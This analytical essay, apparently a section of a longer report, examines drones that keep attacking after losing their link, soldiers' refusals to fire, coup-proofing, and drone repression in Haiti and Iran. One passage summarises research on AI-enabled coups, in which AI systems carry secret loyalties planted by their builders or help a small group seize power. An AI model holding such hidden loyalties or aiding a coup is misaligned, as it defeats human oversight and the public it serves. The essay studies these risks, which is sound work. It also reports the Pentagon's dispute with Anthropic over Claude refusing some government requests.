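The people who could stop the most drones often know the least about any particular strike. A technician might ground a hundred drones without learning that one of them was going to hit prisoners beside a truck. An operator may see the prisoners but, acting alone, can usually save only those in front of that one camera. Earlier refusals still cannot replace the live link, which lets an operator refuse after seeing the target.

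Milgram's volunteers were most obedient, at 92.5%, when they did a supporting job and somebody else gave the shock, which suggests that the people in the middle of this table are less likely to refuse. But supporting workers sometimes refuse. In 1974, Scottish workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride declined to repair engines from Chilean fighter jets because the Chilean air force had bombed the presidential palace in the previous year's coup. They knew who owned the engines and did not need to see a target. The engines sat at the factory for about four years, though it is hard to establish how much this weakened the Chilean air force.

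Pilots have refused in advance too. In 2003, 27 Israeli air force pilots signed a letter saying they would no longer take part in air strikes on Palestinian population centres. They objected to the policy without waiting to be given a particular target. The air force dismissed or grounded those still flying, and other pilots continued the strikes, much as the 38th Group Army had continued without Xu.

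A technician can also refuse in a way the others can't, by setting a drone before launch to return home if it loses contact and the operator can no longer send it commands. Someone else with the same access can set it to continue its attack instead.

### Whether the last chance is the most important

Once an uncrewed weapon has left the ground, the live link is a person's last chance to refuse, unless its makers have built in another way to stop it. It may not be the most important chance. In the political cases, the people who affected the outcome were mostly commanders, officials or whole groups of men, and they acted before an attack began. People who refused alone and close to the killing, as at My Lai, seldom stopped those alongside them. A commander can replace one reluctant drone operator at least as easily as China's leaders replaced a general.

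This pattern may partly reflect which refusals leave a record. A general who refuses may be put on trial, and a crowd of 70,000 that survives is commemorated in a museum, but an operator who quietly steers away from a house leaves no such record. The evidence supports the claim that armies sometimes refuse to attack large, unarmed crowds of their own citizens, and that this can decide a ruler's fate. Hardly anyone has collected the evidence needed to test a similar claim about remote operators attacking an enemy in wartime, so that claim is unsupported.

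Among these cases, only Xu refused before his troops had moved. At Leipzig the police were already in position, and in Moscow the tanks had been on the streets for two days before Yazov changed his mind. In both cities, the people in charge still had time to look at the crowd and think about what would follow. A drone attack could shorten that time to the length of the flight, and a lost link would end it even sooner for everyone, including the commander. Yazov could halt his troops because they could still receive his orders. If he had launched drones at the White House and then lost contact with them, he could not have called them off when he changed his mind.

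## Whether rulers who fear disobedience would choose such weapons

A ruler who distrusts the army may fear that soldiers will refuse to fire or will turn their weapons on the ruler. Fallback autonomy helps against refusal, because an operator can't stop the weapon once the link is lost. But it makes a mutiny more dangerous, because the ruler can't stop the weapon either. The argument's fifth premise, that rulers who fear refusal would favour the design, therefore depends on how they weigh these dangers and whether they have better ways to make people obey.

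### Whom a ruler has to reward

Selectorate theory starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They use "selectorate" for everyone with some say in who rules, and "winning coalition" for the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the whole electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of it or less. In a one-party state the selectorate might be several million party members, and the winning coalition a few thousand officials and officers.

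A ruler stays in power by giving the winning coalition more than a rival could credibly offer. The cheapest way to do this is to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads and honest courts, when the coalition is large, and private rewards, such as cash, houses and import licences, when it is small. Members of a small coalition also have reason to be wary of a rival, who might use their help to take power and then replace them with other people from the selectorate. In the simplest version of the theory, a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new ruler is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

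Suppose a ruler needs the support of 10,000 people out of a selectorate of one million, and pays each of them $10,000 a year. A defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place in the next coalition, and that chance is worth about $100 a year on average. Most supporters will stay loyal unless a rival offers them a great deal up front.

Now suppose armed machines cut the number of people the ruler needs to 100. With the same million to choose from, a defector's chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition falls to one in 10,000, so the current ruler can keep the coalition loyal for much less. But this works only if the 100 are easy to replace. If they operate drones and only 200 people know how, a defector has an even chance of a job under the next ruler, and a rival can win the operators over for far less. A nervous ruler should therefore want few operators but a large pool of possible replacements.

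Selectorate theory explains whom a ruler has to reward. Because it assumes that people act in their own interest, it does not account for a well-paid soldier who refuses to shoot a child.

Unlike a ruler's other supporters, soldiers have the means to take over, since they can use the same weapons against the ruler as against an uprising. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Svolik also argues that a dictator who needs the army against the public gives it bargaining power. Soldiers who know that the dictator can't survive without them can demand more money and more say in government.

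In R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev's model, a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive, because a general who seizes power in the middle of a war inherits the war. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) uses this model to dispute the common view that a ruler facing a strong enemy needs a strong army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. In the model, the danger comes mainly when the ruler and the generals disagree about how serious the threat is.

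Fallback autonomy has spread fastest in the war between Russia and Ukraine. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, fear of a coup is an especially weak explanation for this, because each country faces a dangerous enemy. But revolts can still happen during a war. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries, who had fought for Russia in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove toward Moscow. McMahon and Slantchev's argument is also about armies that overthrow their rulers, and an army with no wish to govern may still refuse to fire.

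### Roff's essay and a reader's reply

Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons in a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She expected the weapons to spread, through open sales or the black market, to governments that could not build them. Authoritarian rulers would want them for use at home, because a ruler who can automate watching and intimidating people no longer has to reward a large police force or militia for doing it. The ruler could even frighten members of the winning coalition into support instead of buying it.

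Roff considers the objection that rulers will always need institutions, whose members expect something in return. She agrees that every tyranny so far has depended on human enforcers, who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", and that every tyrant has therefore had to keep some of them satisfied. But she thinks automated force might end this dependence. Another objection is that terror and constant surveillance rarely work for long before people rise up. Roff replies that how long they work will depend on the ruler's money, foreign aid and technology, and that a few successes would attract imitators.

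Roff's reply about institutions is the weaker of the two. Nobody has seen a fully automated system of repression, but that is no evidence that one would work without people. Somebody has to charge the batteries, load the explosives, repair the cameras and write the software, and these people could go on strike or take a bribe. Automation may well reduce the number of people a ruler has to satisfy, which would be worrying in itself, but she gives no reason to expect the number to reach zero.

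A reader who commented on the essay made a more modest case that needs much less technology. Even if riot-control robots still required a lot of remote supervision, the ruler would need fewer operators than riot police, and digital records would make each operator easier to monitor. The operators would be unarmed and would work in a handful of places, where a few armed loyalists could control many of them. The reader describes this as shrinking the "selectorate", although in selectorate theory the group that shrinks is called the winning coalition.

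Milgram's experiments support part of this, since his volunteers obeyed much more often when the experimenter was in the room than when he gave orders by telephone. An obvious weakness of the plan is that plotters could control every robot by capturing only a few buildings.

A ruler who fears disobedience also depends on the live link. Loyalists watching the operators can see on the screen whether a robot has followed its orders, and any refusal leaves a record that names the operator. Cutting the link would end the operator's chance to refuse, but it would also prevent the loyalists from checking what the robot does.

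### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument from keeping power to taking it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed helpers, who could refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials to remove this check.

They describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person, even when the orders are illegal. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that goes unnoticed until the coup begins, and the systems could pass it on to their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military computers. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few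 battalions have been enough for some past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

Rulers also have reason to hesitate because the software in these weapons could have secret loyalties. A suspicious president can promote cousins, read officers' letters and watch who dines with whom, but none of this helps with software that a contractor wrote. A ruler who replaces distrusted soldiers with machines may only make disloyalty harder to detect.

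Some years before his time at the Pentagon, Horowitz suggested that autocracies might find autonomous weapons especially attractive because they would let leaders centralise control and rely less on people they do not trust. He made this argument in *Who'll Want Artificially Intelligent Weapons?* (2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This is the closest that a specialist on military technology comes to stating the fifth premise, but he was making a prediction about incentives, not reporting what any autocrat had said or bought.

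Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, he listed swarms of fully autonomous weapons among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. He fears that such weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". That March, he said that armies still rely on soldiers with discipline, ethics and norms, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026).

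All these writers worry about armed forces with very few operators or none, but none of their arguments depends on a link failing. One leader can control 10 million drones only if the leader's orders reach them.

### A weapon the ruler cannot call back

Wanting a weapon that needs no operator is different from wanting one that needs no live link. The table compares four designs from the point of view of a ruler who distrusts subordinates.

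| Design | Who could refuse during the flight? | Could the ruler recall it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator controls it, and it returns if the link fails | The operator | Yes, and losing the link also brings it back |
| Operator controls it, and it strikes if the link fails | The operator, until the link fails | Only until the link fails |
| No operator, but it takes orders from the ruler | Nobody, unless its makers built it to refuse some orders | Yes, while the link works |
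| No operator and no link | Nobody, with the same exception | No |

A ruler who feared only that operators would refuse orders might be content with any weapon that needs no operator. One who also feared a plot, a mistake or a change of circumstances would do better with an autonomous weapon that still takes the ruler's orders. Such a ruler would want the weapon to stop its attack if it lost contact, perhaps by returning, whereas fallback autonomy would let it continue.

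Wagner's mutiny shows why the ability to recall a force matters. After Prigozhin agreed to a deal, he could turn the column back about 200 kilometres from Moscow because men in trucks can take a new order by telephone. If he had sent drones with no working link toward the Kremlin, they would have attacked despite the deal. Yazov was also able to reconsider in 1991, when he called off the attack on Moscow's White House.

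A weapon that its operator cannot recall is also useful to a disloyal officer, because once it has been launched at the palace and the link is lost, loyal superiors cannot recall it either. An enemy who captured such weapons could also use them if they worked without input from headquarters. Requiring a launch code from the ruler would solve part of this problem, and the drone would still need no link in flight. But the code would not stop a plotter who was entitled to use it, or prevent a drone from mistaking the ruler's own troops for the enemy.

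Invented numbers can illustrate how much these risks might matter. In the earlier model of lost links, fallback autonomy rescued six strikes out of every 100 from an operator's refusal. Suppose that one disastrous strike, which the ruler would have recalled if possible, does a thousand times as much harm to the ruler as a rescued strike does good. Fallback autonomy would then benefit the ruler only if fewer than six strikes in 100,000 were disasters. At the front, where the worst mistake might be the loss of one of the ruler's own trucks, the harm would be far smaller. The same ruler might therefore allow fallback autonomy in a border war but forbid it within range of the capital.

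Autocrats have often chosen control over military efficiency. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how governments that fear coups keep decisions at the top, promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and discourage units from talking to one another. Saddam Hussein's Iraq did much of this in its war with Iran, and its army fought badly as a result. When defeat began to look like a greater danger than a coup, he relaxed the restrictions on some units, which then fought much better. His example suggests that a ruler who fears disobedience would keep weapons under close control until doing so risked defeat by an outside enemy. Heavy jamming could also lead the ruler to loosen control, but the ruler would then be accepting fallback autonomy despite distrusting subordinates.

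A distrustful ruler has one good reason to want a weapon that needs no link. A ruler can't personally watch a thousand drones, so linked drones would in practice take their orders from the staff who run the network. If every drone turns back when it loses contact, a technician can cancel an attack by unplugging an antenna, and a rebellious general with a jammer could ground the whole force. Fallback autonomy would protect the ruler from both. But the ruler would then have to trust whoever loaded the targets, unable to correct that person's mistakes or treachery.

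### Other ways to make people obey

Rulers also have older methods for dealing with soldiers who might refuse. James Quinlivan described some of them in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Middle Eastern governments that have kept their armies from overthrowing them. These governments give important commands to relatives or members of the ruler's own sect, build a second armed force to balance the regular army, and set up several security agencies that spy on soldiers and on one another.

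Syria's elite units, which obeyed the order to attack protesters in 2011, drew heavily on President Assad's Alawite minority, and many of their members had reason to fear for their families if he fell. Their loyalty kept him in power for another thirteen years, but it had limits. In December 2024, his forces collapsed within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive.

Foreigners can also make reliable enforcers, since they have fewer friends and relatives among the people they may have to shoot. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a large Shia population, has recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and elsewhere into its security forces. But foreigners may be less willing to die for the ruler, and someone has to keep paying them.

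A purge removes the officers a ruler suspects and frightens the rest, but it also deprives the army of experience. Stalin had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and many other senior officers killed, which contributed to the army's poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40.

Armies can punish drone operators in ordinary ways as well. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators, call signs Ernest and Goodwin, died after their commander broke up their team and sent them on an infantry assault. Before the assault, they recorded a video accusing him of corruption. Any operator who heard about the case would understand that a commander could respond to a refusal to strike in the same way, although this dispute was not about one.

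All of these substitutes have drawbacks. Guards may develop ambitions of their own, as Prigozhin did, and frightened officers hide bad news. A machine might eventually be cheaper and more dependable. For now, though, drones make loyalty easier to secure, because a government that needs 50 reliable crews can test, reward and watch them far more thoroughly than it could an army of 50,000. That weakens the case for the riskier step of letting drones strike without operators.

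### What buyers say and what others infer

The published reasons for buying these weapons concern fighting the enemy. Ukrainian units and manufacturers want drones that can get through Russian jamming and need fewer soldiers. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, presenting its thousands of cheap autonomous systems as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. No government, democratic or autocratic, seems to have cited disobedient operators in a public procurement document as a reason for buying fallback autonomy.

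That is only weak evidence that the motive is absent, particularly in autocracies, which publish less about their plans. A ruler who distrusted the army would have good reason not to say so in a tender. But jamming is enough to explain the Russian and Ukrainian drones, so a claim of a hidden motive needs evidence that jamming can't explain. Such evidence might be that a ruler gave the weapons to the presidential guard before the troops at the front, or kept fallback autonomy switched on where nobody was jamming.

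Purchasing patterns don't show whether rulers who fear disobedience would choose such weapons. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that autocracies became more likely to acquire armed drones after China started exporting them around 2011, so part of the reason was that a willing seller had appeared. Most of these drones also had operators and depended on a link, so buying them doesn't show that rulers wanted to do without either.

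China's own position is also hard to interpret. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats defined a lethal autonomous weapon partly by the impossibility of stopping it once it has started, and China said it supported a ban on using such weapons. This fits the idea that a party determined to control its army would insist on being able to recall its weapons. But the definition is so narrow that a government could sign the ban without giving up any weapon it was likely to build, and diplomatic papers are a poor guide to what an army buys.

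### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a government objecting to someone's power to refuse comes from a democracy, where a company was the one refusing. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

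Anthropic gave reliability as its main reason for the limit on weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight they could not show the judgment that professional troops "exhibit every day". He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

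Amodei emphasized oversight more in an interview with CBS News hours after the Pentagon acted against his company. According to the text carried by Versolexis, he said that a large army of drones or robots might operate without human soldiers to decide whom to shoot, and that the country had not yet discussed how to oversee it. He has thus made part of the argument about refusal publicly, as a warning against such weapons.

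Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports.

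This complaint rests on a serious principle. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, and an army that needs its supplier's consent during a war has lost some control over its own operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever wanting a part in operational decisions, which it says are the military's role, and says its two limits concern broad kinds of use.

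The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", Fortune (2026) reports. If he was right, the department fought hard for permission to do something it had no plans to do. It may have done so because it objected to anyone else setting the limit. Officials may also have wanted to keep the option open, but that is an inference, and Parnell's statement is evidence against it.

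The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are installed on military systems, and so cannot change them or shut them down.

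A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took the other side in a parallel case under a different law, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to be unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

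The two courts seem to have considered different kinds of refusal. The California court emphasised that nobody at Anthropic could step in during an operation. It also noted that a well-known set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security users. It added that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the disputed operation. The appeals court was concerned with limits Anthropic had built in beforehand. Those limits resemble a drone's lost-link behaviour, because someone who will not be present decides in advance what the machine will do. An army can look for them by testing the model before using it, but no test covers every order a commander might give.

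In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. They argued that the supply-chain label was a pretext for punishing Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had not explained how lethal autonomous weapons would fit with its commitment to keep military AI within international law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

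This dispute shows that a government was determined not to let a supplier limit how it uses a weapon or other military tool. It does not show that the Pentagon distrusts its drone operators, whom it commands and can discipline or replace, and neither side's case depended on what a weapon should do when it loses its link. The dispute also shows that replacing people with software may not end refusals, because the software's makers may set limits of their own.

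Washington has since tried to deal with that problem through its contracts. The White House's June 2026 memorandum called for AI that respects the chain of command and ordered agencies to end their contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses the company's AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, both traced the order to the quarrel with Anthropic. However, the memorandum allows waivers for pressing needs, and the National Security Agency was reportedly still using one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

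## Whether it matters for repression at home

Protesters rarely have military jammers, which is a problem for the argument's sixth premise, that fallback autonomy would also help a ruler who targets their own people. Without an enemy jamming the live link, few strikes would accidentally bypass an unwilling operator. In the invented example of a radio that fails on 2% of missions, only 0.4% of ordered strikes did so. A ruler who expected drone crews to disobey would be unlikely to pay extra for such a small effect.

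### How a link could still fail

Radio links might be less reliable in a real city than the example assumes, because buildings block signals and a small drone can lose contact as it drops below the rooftops. A government internet shutdown could also cut off a drone that takes its commands over a public mobile network, though a well-equipped force would have its own radios. Iran's government cut all internet access on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, according to Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026).

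Governments also bring weapons home from war. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported atrocities* (2026) says the forces who put down the Iranian protests had orders to use military-grade weapons. If an army moved its drones from a front where signals were jammed to a city with unrest, the drones would keep their fallback autonomy unless somebody switched it off. It might seldom activate there, but it would be available to a commander who wanted to misuse it.

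Such a commander could use deliberate cut-off. Crews who had been told that gunmen were gathering in a square might launch their drones, see protesters with placards and pushchairs on their screens, and be unable to call off the strike because the commander had switched off the transmitter. But this may work only once, since crews who learned what they had done might never trust that commander again.

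An uprising can also turn into a war, in which the rebels may well have jammers. Myanmar is a partial example. After the army seized power in February 2021 and shot protesters, its opponents formed armed groups, built attack drones from commercial parts, and used them on a large scale before the army did. The army has since acquired its own attack drones, and jammers to stop the rebels' drones. Rebels who can buy drones can probably buy jammers too, which would give the army the same reason for fallback autonomy that Russia and Ukraine have.

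But Myanmar's army has not needed to replace its human operators to get attacks carried out. One evening in October 2025, people gathered in Chaung-U, in the centre of the country, to mark a Buddhist festival and protest against military rule. Someone on a motorized army paraglider flew directly above the crowd and dropped bombs, killing about two dozen of them.

### Haiti's drone campaign

The fullest record of a government using small explosive drones on its own territory comes from Haiti, where criminal gangs control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. A task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has attacked the gangs with drones since 1 March 2025. It works with Vectus Global, a private military company led by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. The drones are quadcopters with explosives strapped to them, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including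 60 civilians* (2026).

Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti up to 21 January 2026, according to figures quoted in Small Wars Journal. At least 43 of the dead were adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang, and another 17 were children. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, and that the deadliest killed 57 people. Gang members and relatives of the dead gave Il Post a much higher civilian toll, in the hundreds (*La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti*, 2026).

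Figures from BINUH, the United Nations office in Haiti, allow a comparison between drone strikes and ordinary police work. According to its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), security operations killed at least 1,149 people between January and March 2026. Ground operations accounted for 626 of these deaths, which leaves 523 for drones. Residents with no gang ties made up 41 of the people killed by drones (about 8%) and 155 of those killed in ground operations (about 25%).

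Bystanders seem to have made up a smaller share of the people killed by drones than of those killed by police with guns. That is evidence against assuming that remote weapons must be less discriminating. But the figures depend on who counts as a gang member, which is hard to establish in a district a gang controls, especially after an explosion.

Haiti's drones remain under human control. Il Post describes pilots in goggles who see through the drone's camera until it explodes. None of the published accounts mentions a drone that can carry on autonomously if it loses its link, and the task force has little reason to want one. Nobody seems to have reported the gangs jamming drones, and IntelliNews reports that Human Rights Watch found no evidence of the gangs making much use of drones.

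Such a weapon could hurt people even if it were programmed to respond cautiously to a lost link. On 11 March 2026 a drone fell into the yard of a house in the Martissant district and badly injured two girls, aged seven and nine. One of them lost a foot. BINUH does not say why the drone fell, but an explosive quadcopter that drops when it loses its signal could cause similar injuries.

Haiti also shows an easier way to find people who will carry out strikes. The task force includes nearly 200 foreign contractors and sits outside the normal oversight of the national police. Like Bahrain's foreign recruits, the contractors are unlikely to have relatives in the districts they attack. The government seems to have hired them because its police were losing to the gangs, and there is no sign that the police had refused to fire. But a ruler whose police did refuse could also hire contractors, without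 changing the drones.

Larger drones have killed many more civilians at once in Africa. In January 2022, during Ethiopia's civil war, a drone strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Tigray, killed more than 50. In December 2023, a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 villagers celebrating the Prophet Muhammad's birthday at Tudun Biri, in Kaduna state. People chose that target in error. The army said it had misread what the villagers were doing and taken them for bandits. None of these governments is known to have used fallback autonomy in its attacks at home.

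### The work of repression

A strike drone helps with some of what a government has to do when it faces an uprising. Killing people is not enough, because the government also has to clear the streets and keep them clear, find the organisers, and go on governing afterwards.

| Task | What a strike drone can do | What still takes people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear a square | Kill some of the crowd and frighten the rest into running | Closing streets, using tear gas or water cannon, stopping the crowd from coming back |
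| Arrest organisers | Follow them or kill them | Seizing, questioning and guarding them |
| Search homes | Watch the door | Going inside and looking |
| Hold a district | Attack opponents who return | Staffing checkpoints, patrolling, reopening schools and clinics |

Haiti's government has had trouble with the last of these. Security operations drove gangs out of Bel Air and La Saline, two districts of the capital, earlier in 2026, but gang members gradually returned between July and September, according to a UN News report carried by Global Issues, *Haiti* (2026). A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that there were too few soldiers and police to stay and guard the districts they had taken. He also agreed, with some resignation, that the drones had done good. They had helped the police capture a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, from which officers could see who was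 heading for the capital, though police then had to occupy it.

A second force, backed by the UN, was supposed to help, but it had 981 troops at the end of 2025, against a goal of 2,500 (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026, *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds*). By then the drones had been killing gang members for most of a year, and the gangs had still consolidated their hold on large areas.

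Human Rights Watch's *Iran authorities renewed cycle of protest bloodshed* (2026) reports that security forces in Iran used rifles, shotguns, water cannon, tear gas and beatings against protesters, and made mass arrests. They also hunted for people who had gone home, which involved work it is hard to imagine a drone doing. Amnesty International's *Iran authorities unleash heavily militarized clampdown hide protest massacres* describes a raid on a family's house in the city of Rasht on 9 January. Agents stripped a protester, Amirhossein Ghaderzadeh, and his two sisters, one of them 14, and searched their bodies for shotgun pellets, which would "prove" that they had been at a protest. The agents took him away, and the authorities have since refused to tell his family where he is.

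These tasks weaken Roff's suggestion that automated force might free a ruler from human enforcers. They are a less complete answer to the narrower worry that drones could replace soldiers only for the jobs they would refuse. Soldiers may be most likely to refuse to attack a crowd, as in Moscow in 1991, and strike drones are best at killing. A ruler who expected such a refusal might leave arrests and checkpoints to ordinary police and keep a small drone force for the killing.

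Haiti's drone operations killed nearly nine people each on average. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 operations to kill 12,000 people, the lower end of one range of estimates for Iran's dead. A hundred crews could do that with 14 flights each. This estimate is crude because it applies the rate from one campaign to a very different one, but it suggests that armed drones could make a massacre possible with far fewer willing people. It also counts against the idea that the ruler would need fallback autonomy, because a ruler who can find a hundred willing crews in a country of millions doesn't need to trick unwilling ones.

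Drones might also keep people off the streets without killing many of them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom used it, much as fear of the police does now. One reason the threat might work is that protesters can't talk to a drone. They can talk to soldiers, as Tunisians did in 2011, and may win some of them over. But protesters can't talk to the operator of a drone with a live link either, since the operator may be in a locked room on the other side of town.

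### How Iran's rulers found people to shoot

The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025 and soon became a challenge to the whole political system. State violence rose sharply on 8 January, when security forces had explicit orders to shoot indiscriminately, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran. Videos that Amnesty International verified show them firing from the streets and from the roofs of houses, mosques and police stations.

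The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites estimates that between about 12,000 and 20,000 people, most of them protesters, had died by mid-January. The Iranian government puts the toll at 3,117, including members of the security forces, according to *2026 Iran massacres*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Even the official figure is several times the usual estimates for Beijing in 1989 that put the dead in the hundreds. The protests shrank within days, and the British bulletin reports only one known protest between 14 and 28 January. They resumed in western Iran and at universities in mid-February.

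It is uncertain whether anyone refused to take part. Some men may have aimed high, reported sick or deserted, but an internet shutdown makes this very hard to find out. The outcome shows only that any refusals were too few or too scattered to stop the killing.

The way the state organised its forces probably helped. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Basij, a volunteer militia under its command, did much of the shooting. Iran's rulers created the Guard Corps after the 1979 revolution and have kept it separate from the regular army. Quinlivan found similar second armed forces in other countries whose rulers feared a coup. Guard Corps members' careers, and often their beliefs, depend on the government's survival. Because several forces were on the streets at once, a unit that held back could also expect another to take its place.

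Iran may have used foreigners too. Eyewitnesses in the Kurdish city of Sanandaj said the authorities had brought in militia fighters from Iraq. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also called the protesters "rioters and terrorists" and linked them to the United States and Israel. A young Basij member who believed him would have found it easier to shoot protesters.

Iran's rulers killed thousands of people in a few days using men with guns. They don't seem to have had trouble finding men willing to shoot, which is the problem fallback autonomy would have solved. It might have been more useful to East Germany's government in October 1989, when many of its militiamen stayed at home. But its leaders were still deciding what to do as the crowd went past, so they would have needed a weapon they could recall.

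### When police may kill

The law gives governments much less freedom to kill at home than in war. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which says nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, interprets the treaty in documents called general comments. These carry weight with courts and governments but, unlike the treaty, do not bind states. General Comment 36, from 2019, covers the right to life and says a killing can be arbitrary if it was unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

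According to *A Hazard to Human Rights*, any force police use must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort. UN principles from 1990 allow police to kill intentionally only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles also bar police from using firearms to disperse a peaceful crowd. If a crowd is violent, police may use firearms only against people who pose a grave threat to life, and may never fire indiscriminately.

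A remote weapon can sometimes meet these conditions. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police killed him with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. It is debatable whether they had run out of other options, but he was armed and had said he wanted to kill more officers.

Losing the link matters more under these rules than in war. Suppose that police are flying the drone in the imaginary attack, and that at minute 10 a man beside the truck is shooting at passers-by. The link fails at minute 25. At minute 30 the man puts down his rifle and sits on the kerb. In a war, an enemy soldier who did this would usually still be a lawful target. But police may kill only to stop a threat, and the threat has gone. If their drone finishes its attack at minute 40, it kills a man they should be arresting. An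 officer firing a pistol has a version of the same problem, but only for the fraction of a second the bullet takes to arrive.

Human Rights Watch goes further and doubts that an autonomous weapon could ever judge a threat as well as a person. It gives some good reasons for caution. A protester may wear a helmet or a gas mask without meaning to fight anyone, and a frightened person facing a machine may behave in ways that it takes for aggression. A police officer can also talk somebody down. But software's ability to read people is improving fast enough that a legal case should not depend on it staying poor. The stronger objection to using strike drones on a crowd is that an explosion can't hit the man with the petrol bomb and spare the people next to him, however good the link or the software.

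General Comment 37, a 2020 document on protests, comes closest to addressing fallback autonomy. It says that police must never use "fully autonomous weapons systems" that can kill people at an assembly "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed". The last phrase describes a drone that has lost its link fairly well, but the drone may not count as "fully autonomous" if an operator flew it most of the way and picked the target. A government's lawyers could argue that the human intervention had already happened.

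In 2016, two UN investigators, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, had used wording that leaves less room for this. They wrote that police at an assembly must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", which an officer cannot do once the link has failed.

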